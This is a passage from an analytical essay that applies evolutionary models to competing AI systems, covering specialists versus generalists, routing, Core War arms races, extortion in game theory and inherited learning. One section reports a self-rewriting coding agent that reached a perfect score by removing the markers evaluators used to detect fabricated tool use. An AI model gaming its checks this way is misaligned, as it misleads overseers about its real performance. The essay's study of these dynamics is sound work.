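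This boundary can move as the competitors improve. Egas, Dieckmann and Sabelis (2004) point out in *Evolution Restricts the Coexistence of Specialists and Generalists* that two kinds that can coexist now may not coexist once they evolve. In the simulations in *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes*, competition for resources produced either generalists or specialists, depending on resource abundance, the effects of mutations and the trade-offs between resources. If specialised models became cheaper to build, the boundary would move in their favour because rarer tasks would then be worth a specialist, while a better general model would move it back.

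### Routing

So far the specialist has had to take whatever condition it met. Many animals can choose where to live, and this changes the result. Ravigné, Dieckmann and Olivieri (2009), in *Live Where You Thrive*, modelled a species with two habitats and two traits. One trait, p, sets how well an individual is adapted to each habitat, and the other sets how likely it is to settle in each. For illustration they use these fitness formulas:

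fitness in habitat 1 = 1 − s·p^γ, and fitness in habitat 2 = 1 − s·(1 − p)^γ.

Here s is the greatest possible loss from being badly adapted, and the trade-off is weak when γ is above 1 and strong when it is below 1. With s = 0.8 and γ = 2, a specialist in habitat 1 (p = 0) has a fitness of 1 there and 0.2 in the other habitat, while a generalist (p = 0.5) has 0.8 in both. If individuals settle at random, the specialist averages 0.6 and the generalist wins. But a specialist that can always settle in its own habitat gets 1 and beats the generalist.

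Ravigné and colleagues found that when habitat choice and local adaptation evolve together, their models always produce specialists, even under weak trade-offs, unless genetic constraints prevent it. The two traits reinforce each other. An individual that spends more time in one habitat gains more from adapting to it and, once better adapted, gains more from going there. However, the fitness formulas assume that choosing a habitat does not itself reduce fitness, and this assumption matters a great deal for AI.

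The nearest thing to habitat choice in AI is routing, in which a program reads each task and sends it to a suitable specialist. Return to the two mirror-image specialists and treat their scores as value per task. If the router picks the right specialist with probability r and costs c per task, the routed set beats a generalist with score g when

1.5r + 0.4(1 − r) − c > g.

| Generalist's score | Accuracy a free router needs | Most that a perfect router can cost |
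|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45% | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 73% | 0.3 |
| 1.4 | 91% | 0.1 |

Specialists need very little routing accuracy to beat the original generalist, since sending tasks at random still gives 0.95. If the generalist is nearly as good as the specialists, the router must be accurate, use little computing power and add little delay. Keeping idle specialists ready must also be inexpensive.

Jobs with several steps are harder to route. If a job passes through ten hand-offs and each succeeds 99% of the time, it has about a 90% chance of getting through all of them. At 95% per hand-off, the chance falls to about 60%. A generalist that keeps the whole job in one session avoids these losses, although it can still make mistakes at every step. Routing therefore works better when the work divides into separate, recognisable tasks, such as sorting parcels by destination, than when each step depends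 on the details of the last.

### The case for many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that general capability could come from this kind of division of labour among a large collection of AI services, with no need for one general agent. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as something that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler pictures the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a task that no service can do yet.

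Systems would find the right service for a task by representing both tasks and services as long lists of numbers, with each task close to the services that suit it. Drexler points to an algorithm, used by the retailer Alibaba for product recommendations, that could find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million such lists within milliseconds on one processor. This suggests that looking up a service can take little time and computing power. But the nearest service may not be the right one, and the table above shows how much the choice of service can matter.

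His main argument for specialisation is that many bodies of knowledge have little to do with each other. Organic chemistry and customer relations, for example, can be learned separately and in parallel, and merging the daily work of the two would bring little benefit. He also cites a translation system in which a managing component passed pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles. This is good evidence that dividing labour helps inside a system, but weaker evidence for separate products, because developers trained all the experts together as parts of one network.

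General language models have weakened one part of Drexler's 2019 argument, that it was hard to imagine what generalisation by a single system could even mean across the full range of human knowledge. They have shown that it is at least possible to build one system that covers a very wide range of tasks. It remains open whether narrower systems are better or cheaper at particular tasks, and by how much.

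In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) defend specialisation mainly on grounds of safety and engineering. They count a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks, however complicated it is inside. They argue that larger models trained on more varied data are more vulnerable to leaks of private data and to poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. A narrow component is also easier to test, and its owner can restrict its access. For example, a model that only classifies images doesn't need an internet connection, and a fault in it can do less damage without one.

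These points affect selection only if whoever decides which systems to buy or keep is also harmed by the failures. A hospital that would suffer badly from a data leak might well prefer the narrow system. If the harm falls on third parties, the general system can spread despite being less safe. El-Mhamdi and colleagues come close to this point when they write that generality may serve a system's own interest in autonomy and resilience even if it doesn't serve the interests of those who come to depend on it. They also complain that lobbying left the European Union's AI Act with tighter restrictions on some specialised models than on general ones. If they are right, the law also gives general systems an advantage.

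Security flaws can also favour specialists, because a rare failure across every task lowers a generalist's geometric mean. Suppose a general model scores 1.2 in most years, but one year in ten a flaw cuts its score to 0.3 on every task. Its arithmetic mean is 1.11, but its geometric mean is only about 1.04. Ten specialists with the same odds and independent flaws would together have a geometric mean close to 1.11, provided an owner keeps rebalancing them. Breadth protects a lineage from changes in demand but exposes all of its work to a single fault. If the ten specialists share the same underlying model, they lose much of their advantage.

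El-Mhamdi and colleagues also draw on economics. Adam Smith observed that dividing pin-making into eighteen operations raised output, and that the size of the market limits how far work can be divided. The same limit applies to the invoice reader. David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage holds that a producer can still contribute by concentrating on what it does relatively well, even if a rival is better at everything.

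Ricardo's argument about comparative advantage is weaker for software than for countries. Suppose a general model can review 10 contracts or answer 100 emails per hour on one processor, and a small model can review 1 contract or answer 50 emails. If each is tied to its own processor, the small model should answer emails and free the general one for contracts. But if the owner can load the general model onto both processors, there is no reason to run the small one. To be worth running, a specialised model must then do more of some task per hour of computing than its rival, or have a resource its rival can't use, such as a company's private data. Small models can realistically meet the first condition, since they often need much less computing per task.

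### Why tools might become agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition pushes bounded systems towards becoming agents. In this essay, a tool gives people information to act on, while an agent acts on its own. The economic argument is that people slow the work down. If a human check takes half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed. The human check may also stop improving the results. Gwern writes that in chess played by humans with computer help, the humans added a great deal at first, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided the games.

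The essay also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always work as a tool by doing nothing except reporting an answer, so it does at least as well as the tool, and better where other actions help. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploration to outweigh its losses. The second condition can easily fail, as the bandit calculations showed.

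This argument is about agency, which is separate from breadth. A program that trades one kind of share without human approval is both an agent and a narrow specialist. A similar proof for breadth would say that a generalist can always match any specialist by ignoring its other skills. That holds only if those skills don't make it worse at the task. They did in the example at the start, where the generalist scored 0.9 and the specialist scored 1.5. The proof also leaves out the resources needed to run the unused skills.

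Gwern and Drexler disagree less about breadth than their conclusions suggest. Gwern's list of the advantages of agents includes choosing what to compute and using outside software and databases. Such an agent can serve as the router in Drexler's scheme, passing parts of a job to the specialised programs that do them best. Pressure towards agency could then produce one broad coordinator and many narrow tools, provided that the improvement from a tool outweighs the resources used to call it.

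### When skills transfer

The argument for generalists is strongest if learning one task improves performance on others. Although El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialisation, they describe a statistical version of this argument called Stein's paradox. Someone estimating three or more quantities can reduce the total expected error by pooling the data, even if the quantities are unrelated.

How much this helps depends on how similar the quantities are. Suppose we measure ten quantities once each, with an error variance of 1. Estimating them separately gives a total expected squared error of 10. A standard pooled method pulls all ten measurements towards one value chosen beforehand. If every true value equals the chosen one, the total error drops to 2. If every true value lies 10 units away, it drops only to about 9.94. The pooled method lowers the total error but may make the estimate of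 one particular quantity worse, so a customer who needs only that quantity has no reason to prefer it.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the argument leaves out computing costs and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Both objections are fair, but pooling related tasks still has a benefit. The disagreement with Drexler is therefore partly a factual one about how much different tasks have in common. Training one model on both organic chemistry and customer relations gains almost nothing, and may waste capacity, if the two fields share little. But if both rely on the same reading and reasoning skills, separate models would each have to learn them.

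Transfer can also favour a specialised product built from broad training. Drexler's own example is a translation service, which would translate better if it knew history, psychology and chemistry, even though users could ask it only to translate. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also want AI to specialise, but their goal is an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at any important task. Their proposal therefore puts the breadth in the learning process that produces the specialists.

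A company can now take a general model, restrict it to insurance claims and sell it as a claims system. If fifty specialised products built this way on the same model succeed, specialists have become more common among products, but the underlying model that has spread is a generalist. Sales figures for specialised products therefore can't show whether selection has favoured specialist or generalist models unless they also record which model each product runs on.

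## What happens when competitors adapt to one another?

Unlike the changing conditions described so far, rivals change in response to each other. Suppose a bank's fraud detector catches 90% of attempted frauds. Criminals work out what triggers it and change their methods, and the catch rate falls to 70%. The developer retrains the detector on the new frauds and gets it back to 90%. The bank has paid for a year's work and is no safer than before, but without that work the detector would still catch only 70%.

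When competitors continually adapt to one another, each must keep changing to hold its place. Biologists call this Red Queen dynamics, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

The bank's detector learned nothing while in use. Its developer made all the adaptations between versions, so constant change may not favour systems that learn in use.

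### An arms race between fixed programs

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied an arms race of this kind in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, a ring of 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. The computer executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. Nothing separates code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions or stop an opponent's process by planting a fatal instruction where that process is about to run. Some warriors scatter these "bombs" through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for their opponent before attacking.

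The last warrior running wins, but the score also depends on how long each one survives. In a two-warrior battle, the simulator gives out two points at an even rate throughout and splits them between the warriors still alive. If both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5.

The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to vary the warriors. They gave it a short manual and a warrior's code and told it to make changes that might improve the warrior. Larger models did not do significantly better in early tests. To stop the search from settling too soon on one design, the researchers sorted warriors into a grid by how many processes each one started and how much memory it used. A new warrior replaced the one in its cell only if it scored higher. When the researchers removed the grid and made all the warriors compete for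 a single place, the results were significantly worse.

In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of 294 human-written warriors, which stayed fixed. A program that the language model wrote at its first attempt beat only 1.7% of them on average. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 283 of them (96.3%), but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, so each search had mostly produced a specialist against its own target.

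Together, the specialists would be hard to beat if something could identify each opponent and choose the right specialist to face it, as a router does with tasks. Core War has no router, so each warrior has to face every opponent with the same code.

In the main experiment, each round added an opponent. The researchers started with a human-written warrior and evolved a champion to beat it. They then evolved a second champion in battles against both, and each later champion against all of its predecessors at once. They repeated this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors.

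Over the rounds, champions on average beat or tied with a growing share of these 317. One champion beat 80.13% of them and tied with a further 4.41%. The researchers chose it as an example of a strong warrior, so it shows how well the method can do rather than its typical result.

Breadth also increased when each new warrior faced only the latest champion or the latest three. Apparently a few opponents are enough to favour breadth if they keep changing, although these searches still started from the code of all the earlier champions.

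Warriors that faced up to ten earlier champions produced 77% fewer cycles than warriors that faced only one. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Where cycles are common, no fixed program is best against every opponent, so a player that can learn what its opponent is doing and switch strategies has an advantage. There is much less to gain from switching if one program beats nearly all the others.

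Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code did not converge. Kumar and colleagues recorded each champion's scores against all 317 human-written warriors, and these scores varied less between runs in later rounds. The researchers compare this to insects and mammals evolving eyes independently.

This convergence was weak. It did not appear in every run and became visible only when the researchers pooled many of them. By the trend they fitted, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Champions within a run also changed less in later rounds, but partly because adding an eleventh opponent alters the test less than adding a second. All the runs used the same language model and scoring rule, which may have pushed them in the same direction.

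The experiment is evidence that competition can favour breadth, but not that it favours learning. A warrior may rewrite its own instructions during a battle, but it starts the next battle from its original code. Lasting adaptation happened only in the search that produced the next warrior. The population contained no learners, so selection could not favour them. The breadth was also limited, since even the best champion could only play Core War. The closest commercial equivalent is a fraud detector that its developer tests against every known trick before release.

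### Learning what other players want

*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) sets up a contest between players who learn in different ways. In the simplest version, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then chooses between the two outcomes on that side. Suppose the first mover gets 10 or 1 on the left and 6 or 4 on the right. The left has the higher average, 5.5 against 5, but it is the wrong choice if the second mover prefers the outcome that gives the first mover 1.

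Each player knows its own payoffs but not the other's. A naive player treats each new combination of outcomes as a separate game, so it can't apply what it learned in one game to the next. A sophisticated player watches what second movers choose and infers which outcomes they prefer. If they chose outcome A over B in one game, it expects them to do so in every other game where A and B are the options.

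This gives the sophisticated player far less to learn. With 20 possible outcomes there are only 190 pairs, but there are 20⁴ = 160,000 different games, because each of the four end points can have any of the 20 outcomes.

One new outcome arrives each period. When the pool contains m outcomes, the players play about m^α games before the next one arrives, so new outcomes arrive faster when α is low. If α is 2 and there are 20 outcomes, they play 400 games. The newest outcome has added only 19 pairs, so sophisticated players can keep up. The total number of games played so far is less than 20³ = 8,000, so naive players have met at most 5% of the possible games. With 100 outcomes, they have met at most 1%.

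| Arrival of new outcomes | Sophisticated players | Naive players | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast (α below 1) | Cannot learn preferences in time | Find nearly every game new | Depends on what each does when it lacks information |
| Intermediate (α between 1 and 3) | Learn nearly all the preferences | Find nearly every game new | Sophisticated |
| Slow (α above 3) | Learn nearly all the preferences | Have met most games before | Naive players may draw level |

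The upper limit of 3 applies when there are two choices at each turn. With A choices it is A² − 1, so three choices would raise it to 8. Robalino and Robson prove that in the intermediate range, players who infer preferences and respond to them in the best way eventually take over the population. (The last mover doesn't need this ability, because it only has to pick the outcome it likes best.)

The result still holds if sophistication carries a small penalty in every game. But when new outcomes arrive slowly, the same penalty could give naive players the advantage. Robalino and Robson also note that naive players may need more memory, since they must remember whole games instead of pairs.

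Although both kinds of player learn, a naive player in the intermediate range hardly ever meets the same game twice, so it behaves much like a fixed system that follows a rule based on its own payoffs. The model therefore supports learning over fixed behaviour, as long as the lessons carry over to new situations. For example, a purchasing agent that learns a supplier cares more about early payment than price can use that knowledge whatever it buys next, whereas an agent that only remembers which offers succeeded for printers has to start again when it buys desks.

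The model does not cover open-ended learning. The players learn more about one another's preferences, but they never acquire new kinds of skill, and the order of moves never changes. The proof also assumes that preferences are stable, that all players can see past choices, and that no player passes up an action certain to be best for it.

Another condition is that each role has a large population and players meet at random. If the same two players met every time, the second mover might sometimes choose an outcome it disliked to mislead the first mover about its preferences. This is pointless in a large population, because one player's choices have no noticeable effect on what others learn. But if two AI systems negotiate with each other every day, each has a reason to influence what the other learns.

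### An opponent that never gives way

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect AI agents that adapt while deployed to have an advantage over those that do not. But adapting can be a weakness against an opponent that never changes. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Two delivery robots play a similar game if they keep meeting in a corridor where only one can pass. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the robot choosing the row.

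| | Other robot yields | Other robot insists |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Insist | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other robot insists with probability p, yielding earns 3 − 2p on average and insisting earns 5 − 5p, so yielding is better when p is above two-thirds. A learner that meets a robot with a fixed rule of always insisting will soon discover that it does better by yielding. If they meet 100 times and the learner insists for the first four rounds, then yields for the rest, the learner earns 96 points and the fixed robot earns 480.

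The learner is right to yield, because yielding earns it 1 point instead of 0. Learning faster would increase its total, but each round saved would earn it 1 extra point and the fixed robot 5.

Selection wouldn't necessarily fill the corridors with robots that always insist, because as these robots become more common, they meet each other more often and get nothing. Suppose that when two learners meet, one settles into yielding and the other into insisting, and each role is equally likely. Learners then average 3 against each other. If a share p of all robots always insist, and each robot has long series of encounters with partners drawn at random, then, ignoring the first few rounds, an insister averages 5 − 5p and a learner 3 − 2p.

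The insisters do better until they make up two-thirds of the population, after which the learners do better. So selection produces a stable mixture in which every robot averages 1.67 points, compared with 3 if all were learners. If each robot loses 10 points in a collision, the insisters' share stops rising at about 15%. Commitment therefore works best when few others are committed and a clash does little damage.

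The learner also has to find out that its opponent will not give way. It can learn this from repeated meetings, the opponent's reputation or the opponent's code. If it meets an unknown robot only once, it has no reason to treat that robot differently from the rest. Two fixed robots can't avoid a collision even if they can read each other's code. Hammond and colleagues list extortion and rigid or mistaken commitments among the risks of systems with many agents.

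### Extortion strategies

In chicken, the fixed robot wins by never giving way. Press and Dyson (2012) found in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player can also exploit a learner while cooperating most of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the iterated version, the same players repeat the game indefinitely.

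An extortion strategy consists of four fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round. Whatever the opponent does, they force the long-run average scores to satisfy

own score − 1 = χ × (opponent's score − 1),

where χ (the Greek letter chi) is the extortion factor and is greater than 1. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gains three points for every extra point that the opponent earns.

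One extortionate strategy with a factor of 3 cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the extortioner did, 7/26 after only the opponent did, and 0 after both defected. If the opponent always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating, and each averages 1 point per round. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 in the long run. The opponent then averages 3 × 7/11, or 1.91, while the extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or 3.73.

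A learner that cares only about its own score prefers 1.91 to 1, so it learns to cooperate. Press and Dyson simulated a player that repeatedly made small changes to improve its score against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every run, the player ended up at the extortioner's best outcome, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens, though they did prove that a longer memory gives the learner no advantage. The extortioner can't demand too much, however, because a very high factor leaves the learner with almost nothing to gain by cooperating.

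According to Press and Dyson, an extortioner facing such an opponent can "go to lunch" and leave its strategy running. An opponent that recognises the extortion can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both players, in the hope that the extortioner will lower its factor. But refusing is useless if the extortioner is a program that cannot change.

People also give in to extortion, at least in the laboratory. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment that paired people with computer opponents. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate programs scored higher than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

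### When extortioners meet each other

A strategy that wins its matches may still fail to spread. Successful extortioners leave more copies, which then have to play each other. If two copies both have an extortion factor of 3, the amount each scores above 1 has to be three times the amount the other does, which is only possible if both score exactly 1.

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) showed that extortion is not evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare newcomer can do better once nearly everyone has adopted it. In a population of extortioners with a factor of 3, a newcomer that always cooperates averages 1.91, while the extortioners around it average close to 1.

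Suppose instead that the rest of the population are learners that cooperate with each other and give in to extortioners. If extortioners make up a share p of the population, they average p + 3.73(1 − p), and learners average 1.91p + 3(1 − p). Extortion spreads until these averages are equal, at about 44% of the population, much as the insisters did in chicken.

Extortion does worse against strategies that cooperate with their own kind but do not give in. Adami and Hintze tested one called Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good payoff (3 or 5) and switches after a bad one (0 or 1). They matched it against a strategy that holds any opponent's average payoff at 2, which is related to extortion but is not itself extortionate. Pavlov lost every match, averaging 2 to its opponent's score of about 2.45. However, two Pavlov players get 3 each when they meet, while two copies of the opposing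 strategy get only 2 each.

If a share s of the population plays Pavlov, Pavlov's average score is 2 + s and its rival's is 2 + 0.45s, so Pavlov scores higher whenever s is above zero. In simulations with 1,024 agents, Pavlov likewise displaced the strategy that had beaten it in every match.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified generous strategies that do especially well in populations. A generous player cooperates fully with other cooperators, punishes defection only mildly, and loses more than its opponent when cooperation breaks down. Stewart and Plotkin started 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players with extortion strategies and let new variants arise. On average, the populations evolved towards generosity.

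Too much generosity would leave a population open to exploitation. In a population of 100 under weak selection, no newcomer is favoured over a generous strategy if, when cooperation breaks down, the opponent loses at least about half as much as the generous player. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy based only on the previous round, populations spent more than 100 times longer near these resistant strategies than expected by chance.

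These results are good evidence against the idea that extortion would take over, but they do not show that learners would. Like extortion, Pavlov and the generous strategies are fixed rules. They react to the previous round, but experience does not change how they react. In these models, a fixed cooperative rule is often the best response to a fixed exploitative one.

An extortioner could avoid harming its own kind if it recognised them. Adami and Hintze added a tag to the strategy that holds its opponents' score at 2, so that copies could identify and cooperate with each other. Against players that always defect, the tagged strategy takes over if it starts with more than 20% of the population. They expect the advantage to be short-lived, because rivals can evolve to imitate the tag. It might last longer in software, since a developer can give every copy a digital signature that is very hard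 to forge.

Extortion can also persist in very small groups, where holding a rival back helps almost as much as getting ahead. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found that extortion did well only in populations of about ten or fewer. In larger populations, extortioners sometimes helped cooperation start by displacing players that always defected, but cooperative strategies then replaced the extortioners.

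### When the two sides are separate populations

Extortioners don't have to play their own kind if the two sides of the game come from separate populations. For example, buyers' agents deal with sellers' agents, and a host deals with the microbes living inside it. Extortion can then last even when both populations are large.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and microbes that evolved at different speeds. When both evolved equally fast, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they did better at first because they adjusted quickly to their hosts. But in the long run, the hosts evolved extortion strategies, and the microbes adapted by cooperating. With the simulation's parameters, the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus, the gains above what mutual defection would have given.

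Biologists call it the Red King effect when the side that evolves more slowly gets the larger share of the benefits. The hosts had to evolve slowly to get that share. A host whose microbes always cooperate can gain more in the short run by always defecting, but selection would then no longer favour cooperation among the microbes.

In an online marketplace, the operator might revise its pricing program once a year, while sellers' agents adjust their offers every day. Each agent would learn to accept any enforced terms that were better than no sale, so the operator could keep most of the gains from trade. The pricing program would then benefit from being fixed, even if the sellers' agents were much more capable. The comparison is less apt if sellers can leave for another marketplace, because the operator then has competitors too.

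The slower-evolving side in the model still had to find an extortion strategy before it could benefit from keeping it. A developer can do something similar by fixing a system's behaviour during deployment and revising it between versions. A developer can also fix only part of the system. For example, a purchasing agent could have a price ceiling that nothing in a negotiation can change, and still learn which suppliers deliver on time. It would get better terms from suppliers that adapt to the ceiling, but it would fail to reach a deal with any supplier whose program had a fixed minimum above that ceiling.

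## What changes when learned improvements can be inherited or copied?

An AI purchasing agent that has learned which suppliers deliver on time can save that knowledge in a file for its replacement. A fruit fly's offspring may inherit a better ability to learn, but they don't inherit what their parent learned, so each one still has to taste quinine to learn to avoid it.

Inheritance makes learning worthwhile in more jobs. The agent that writes one report a month would have needed more than 25 reports to overtake a fixed system, but its developer replaced it after six. If each version inherits the previous version's notes, the fifth version overtakes the fixed system, a little over two years after the first version started. But competitors can also obtain lessons stored in a file and benefit from them without having made the same mistakes.

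### How fast a lineage adapts

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how quickly a population recovers from a change in its environment under selection alone, selection with inherited learning, and selection with both inherited learning and a search that the system itself directs. In the model, each member of a lineage takes one of two actions in each generation, and chance determines which action succeeds for everyone. Members that took the successful action leave m offspring each, and the rest leave none. The lineage's behaviour, f, is the share of its members that take the first action, and p is the probability that this action succeeds.

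Suppose m, the number of offspring after a success, is 2, and p, the probability that the first action succeeds, is 0.8. A lineage that splits evenly between the actions stays the same size, because half its members leave two offspring each and the other half leave none. If 80% take the first action, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 when that action succeeds and shrinks to 0.4 of its size when it fails, for a geometric mean of about 1.21. If all of them take it, the lineage doubles until the first failure and then dies out. Long-run growth is always highest when f, the fraction taking the first action, equals p. Splitting the lineage this way is a form of bet-hedging.

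Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently its growth regret:

regret = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

For the lineage that splits evenly, this is about 0.193, the natural logarithm of 1.21. When f is close to p, regret rises with the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap removes about three-quarters of the regret.

Suppose that p has just moved permanently from 0.5 to 0.8. Most of the population still behaves in the way that was best at 0.5, but a small lineage already behaves in the way that is best at 0.8. This adapted lineage has a growth advantage, Δ, of 0.193. If behaviour is fixed, the population improves only as the adapted lineage displaces the rest, and in the long run the population's regret falls at a rate of 2Δ per generation.

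When learning is inherited, the maladapted lineage also closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap in each generation, and regret falls at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ). This is faster than selection alone if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), about 0.175 here. λ depends on how much a system learns and how much of that learning the next generation receives, so an agent that closes half the gap while in use must pass on more than about 35% of its improvement for regret to fall faster than under selection alone.

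In the version with search, the system also generates n variants of its behaviour each generation. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to ρ. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and learning continues from there.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Regret removed per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.386 | 32% |
| Inherited learning, λ = 0.1 | 0.211 | 19% |
| Inherited learning, λ = 0.3 | 0.713 | 51% |
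| Learning with λ = 0.1 and one variant with ρ = 0.5 | 0.824 | 56% |

Adding one variant makes the slower learner the fastest adapter in the table. Each further variant also increases the rate, but by less than the one before. When ρ is 0.5, the first variant adds 0.61 to the rate, and the total gain cannot exceed 1.39 however many are generated. If each variant uses 5% of the resources of a round of learning and λ is 0.1, total resource use is lowest with five variants when ρ is 0.5, three when ρ is 0.2, and none when ρ is 0.005.

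Behaviour in this model is one number, so the results concern learning and its inheritance. They do not bear on breadth or open-endedness.

### Waiting for the right variant

In the example, the adapted lineage needs about 48 generations to make up half the population if it starts as one member in 10,000, and about 72 if it starts as one in a million. If no member has the right behaviour, selection alone can't produce it, because the model has no mutation. A population of learners can acquire the behaviour without waiting for an adapted lineage to spread.

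This delay makes the threshold for λ less important. With λ at 0.1, inherited learning reduces regret more slowly than selection in the long run. But if the adapted lineage starts as one in 10,000, learning cuts regret to 1% of its starting value in about 24 generations, while selection takes about 60. Selection would overtake learning only after roughly 100 generations, when hardly any regret remains under either process.

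Lo and Zhao simulated a smaller change, from 0.4 to 0.6, with the same starting share and λ. Regret fell to 1% of its initial level in about 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with inherited learning, and 6.2 with learning and one variant per generation. With selection alone, regret took 125 generations to fall by 90%.

### Catching up with a fixed rival

A learning population adapts faster, but its learners do not displace the lineage that had the right behaviour from the start. That fixed lineage does better throughout, though only because it happened to start with the right behaviour. Its advantage shrinks towards zero as the learners improve, so the ratio between the two levels off. In the 0.5-to-0.8 example, if each starts with half the population, the fixed lineage typically ends up with about 75% when λ is 0.1 and about 60% when λ is 0.3.

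The model also leaves out two factors that would change this result in opposite directions. First, it assumes that learning does not slow growth. If learning reduced the learners' growth by 2% in every generation, the fixed lineage would keep gaining share even after the learners had caught up, going from 75% to 99% in roughly another 170 generations. Second, the environment shifts only once. If the best behaviour moved back to 0.5, the lineage fixed at 0.8 would lose 0.223 per generation for as long as that lasted, while the learners would adjust again.

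### Learning towards the wrong target

The search depends on an evaluator, which may be wrong. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.8, but the evaluator rewards closeness to 0.7. Lo and Zhao prove that the lineage then approaches 0.7 exactly as fast as it would have approached the right target, and that extra variants only get it there sooner. Meanwhile, its measured performance keeps improving. In an example they cite, a descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that evaluators used to detect fabricated tool use.

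In this case the fixed lineage still displaces the learner, because it keeps a growth advantage of about 0.026 per generation. But it takes roughly 350 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population, compared with 48 against a rival that learns nothing. Learning towards a nearly correct target can therefore keep an inferior lineage going for a long time. In a market, customers would have to correct this by judging systems by their results and not by the evaluator's scores.

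### Designing successors

Lo and Zhao hold λ and ρ constant, so no system in their model becomes better at improving. Harris models lineages that can become better at it, since each program designs its successors and humans only allocate computing power. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, and a lineage never returns to an earlier design.

In this model, a program's lineage exponent determines its long-run success. The lineage exponent is the geometric mean, over all generations, of the average fitness of the program's descendants in each generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4, but its descendants all have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and its descendants all have a fitness of 1.2. One copy of A becomes four in the first generation and stays at four. One copy of B takes nine generations to overtake A, but after 30 generations it has nearly 200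 descendants, or 98% of the combined population.

The model takes an arithmetic average within each generation, so it does not penalise erratic design in itself. A program that produces nine failures and one successor with a fitness of 12 does as well in that generation as a program whose ten successors all have a fitness of 1.2. However, every generation needs some computing power. If the people in charge shut program B down because of its first results, its talent for design gives it no advantage.

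A descendant's lineage exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. If all these exponents settle to definite values, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share, however well it is doing now, a process Harris calls winnowing.

Fitness doesn't necessarily rise, because a lineage in which every program designs a slightly worse successor satisfies all the model's assumptions. In biology, too, a type with high fitness can lose because its offspring are unlike it. Imagine two organisms whose offspring differ from them at random in two traits. One has a peak fitness of 2, but its offspring typically stray as far as the peak is wide. The other has a peak fitness of 1, but its peak is ten times as wide. By the formula in Harris, their long-run growth factors are about 0.76 and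 0.90, so the organism with the lower peak wins. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, called "survival of the flattest". Deliberate redesign isn't random, but a design that still works after people modify it may have a similar advantage over a better one that changes easily break.

### Why unchanging copies can win

Harris then assumes locking, which means that every program has at least probability η of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches that limit and locked copies take over.

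Suppose the limit is 2 and η is 0.1. A locked lineage at the limit doubles in each generation. A lineage at the limit that is still redesigning itself gains nothing from further redesign and loses a tenth of its successors, which become locked copies, so it grows by a factor of 1.8 at most. After 50 generations, the locked lineage has grown about 194 times as much.

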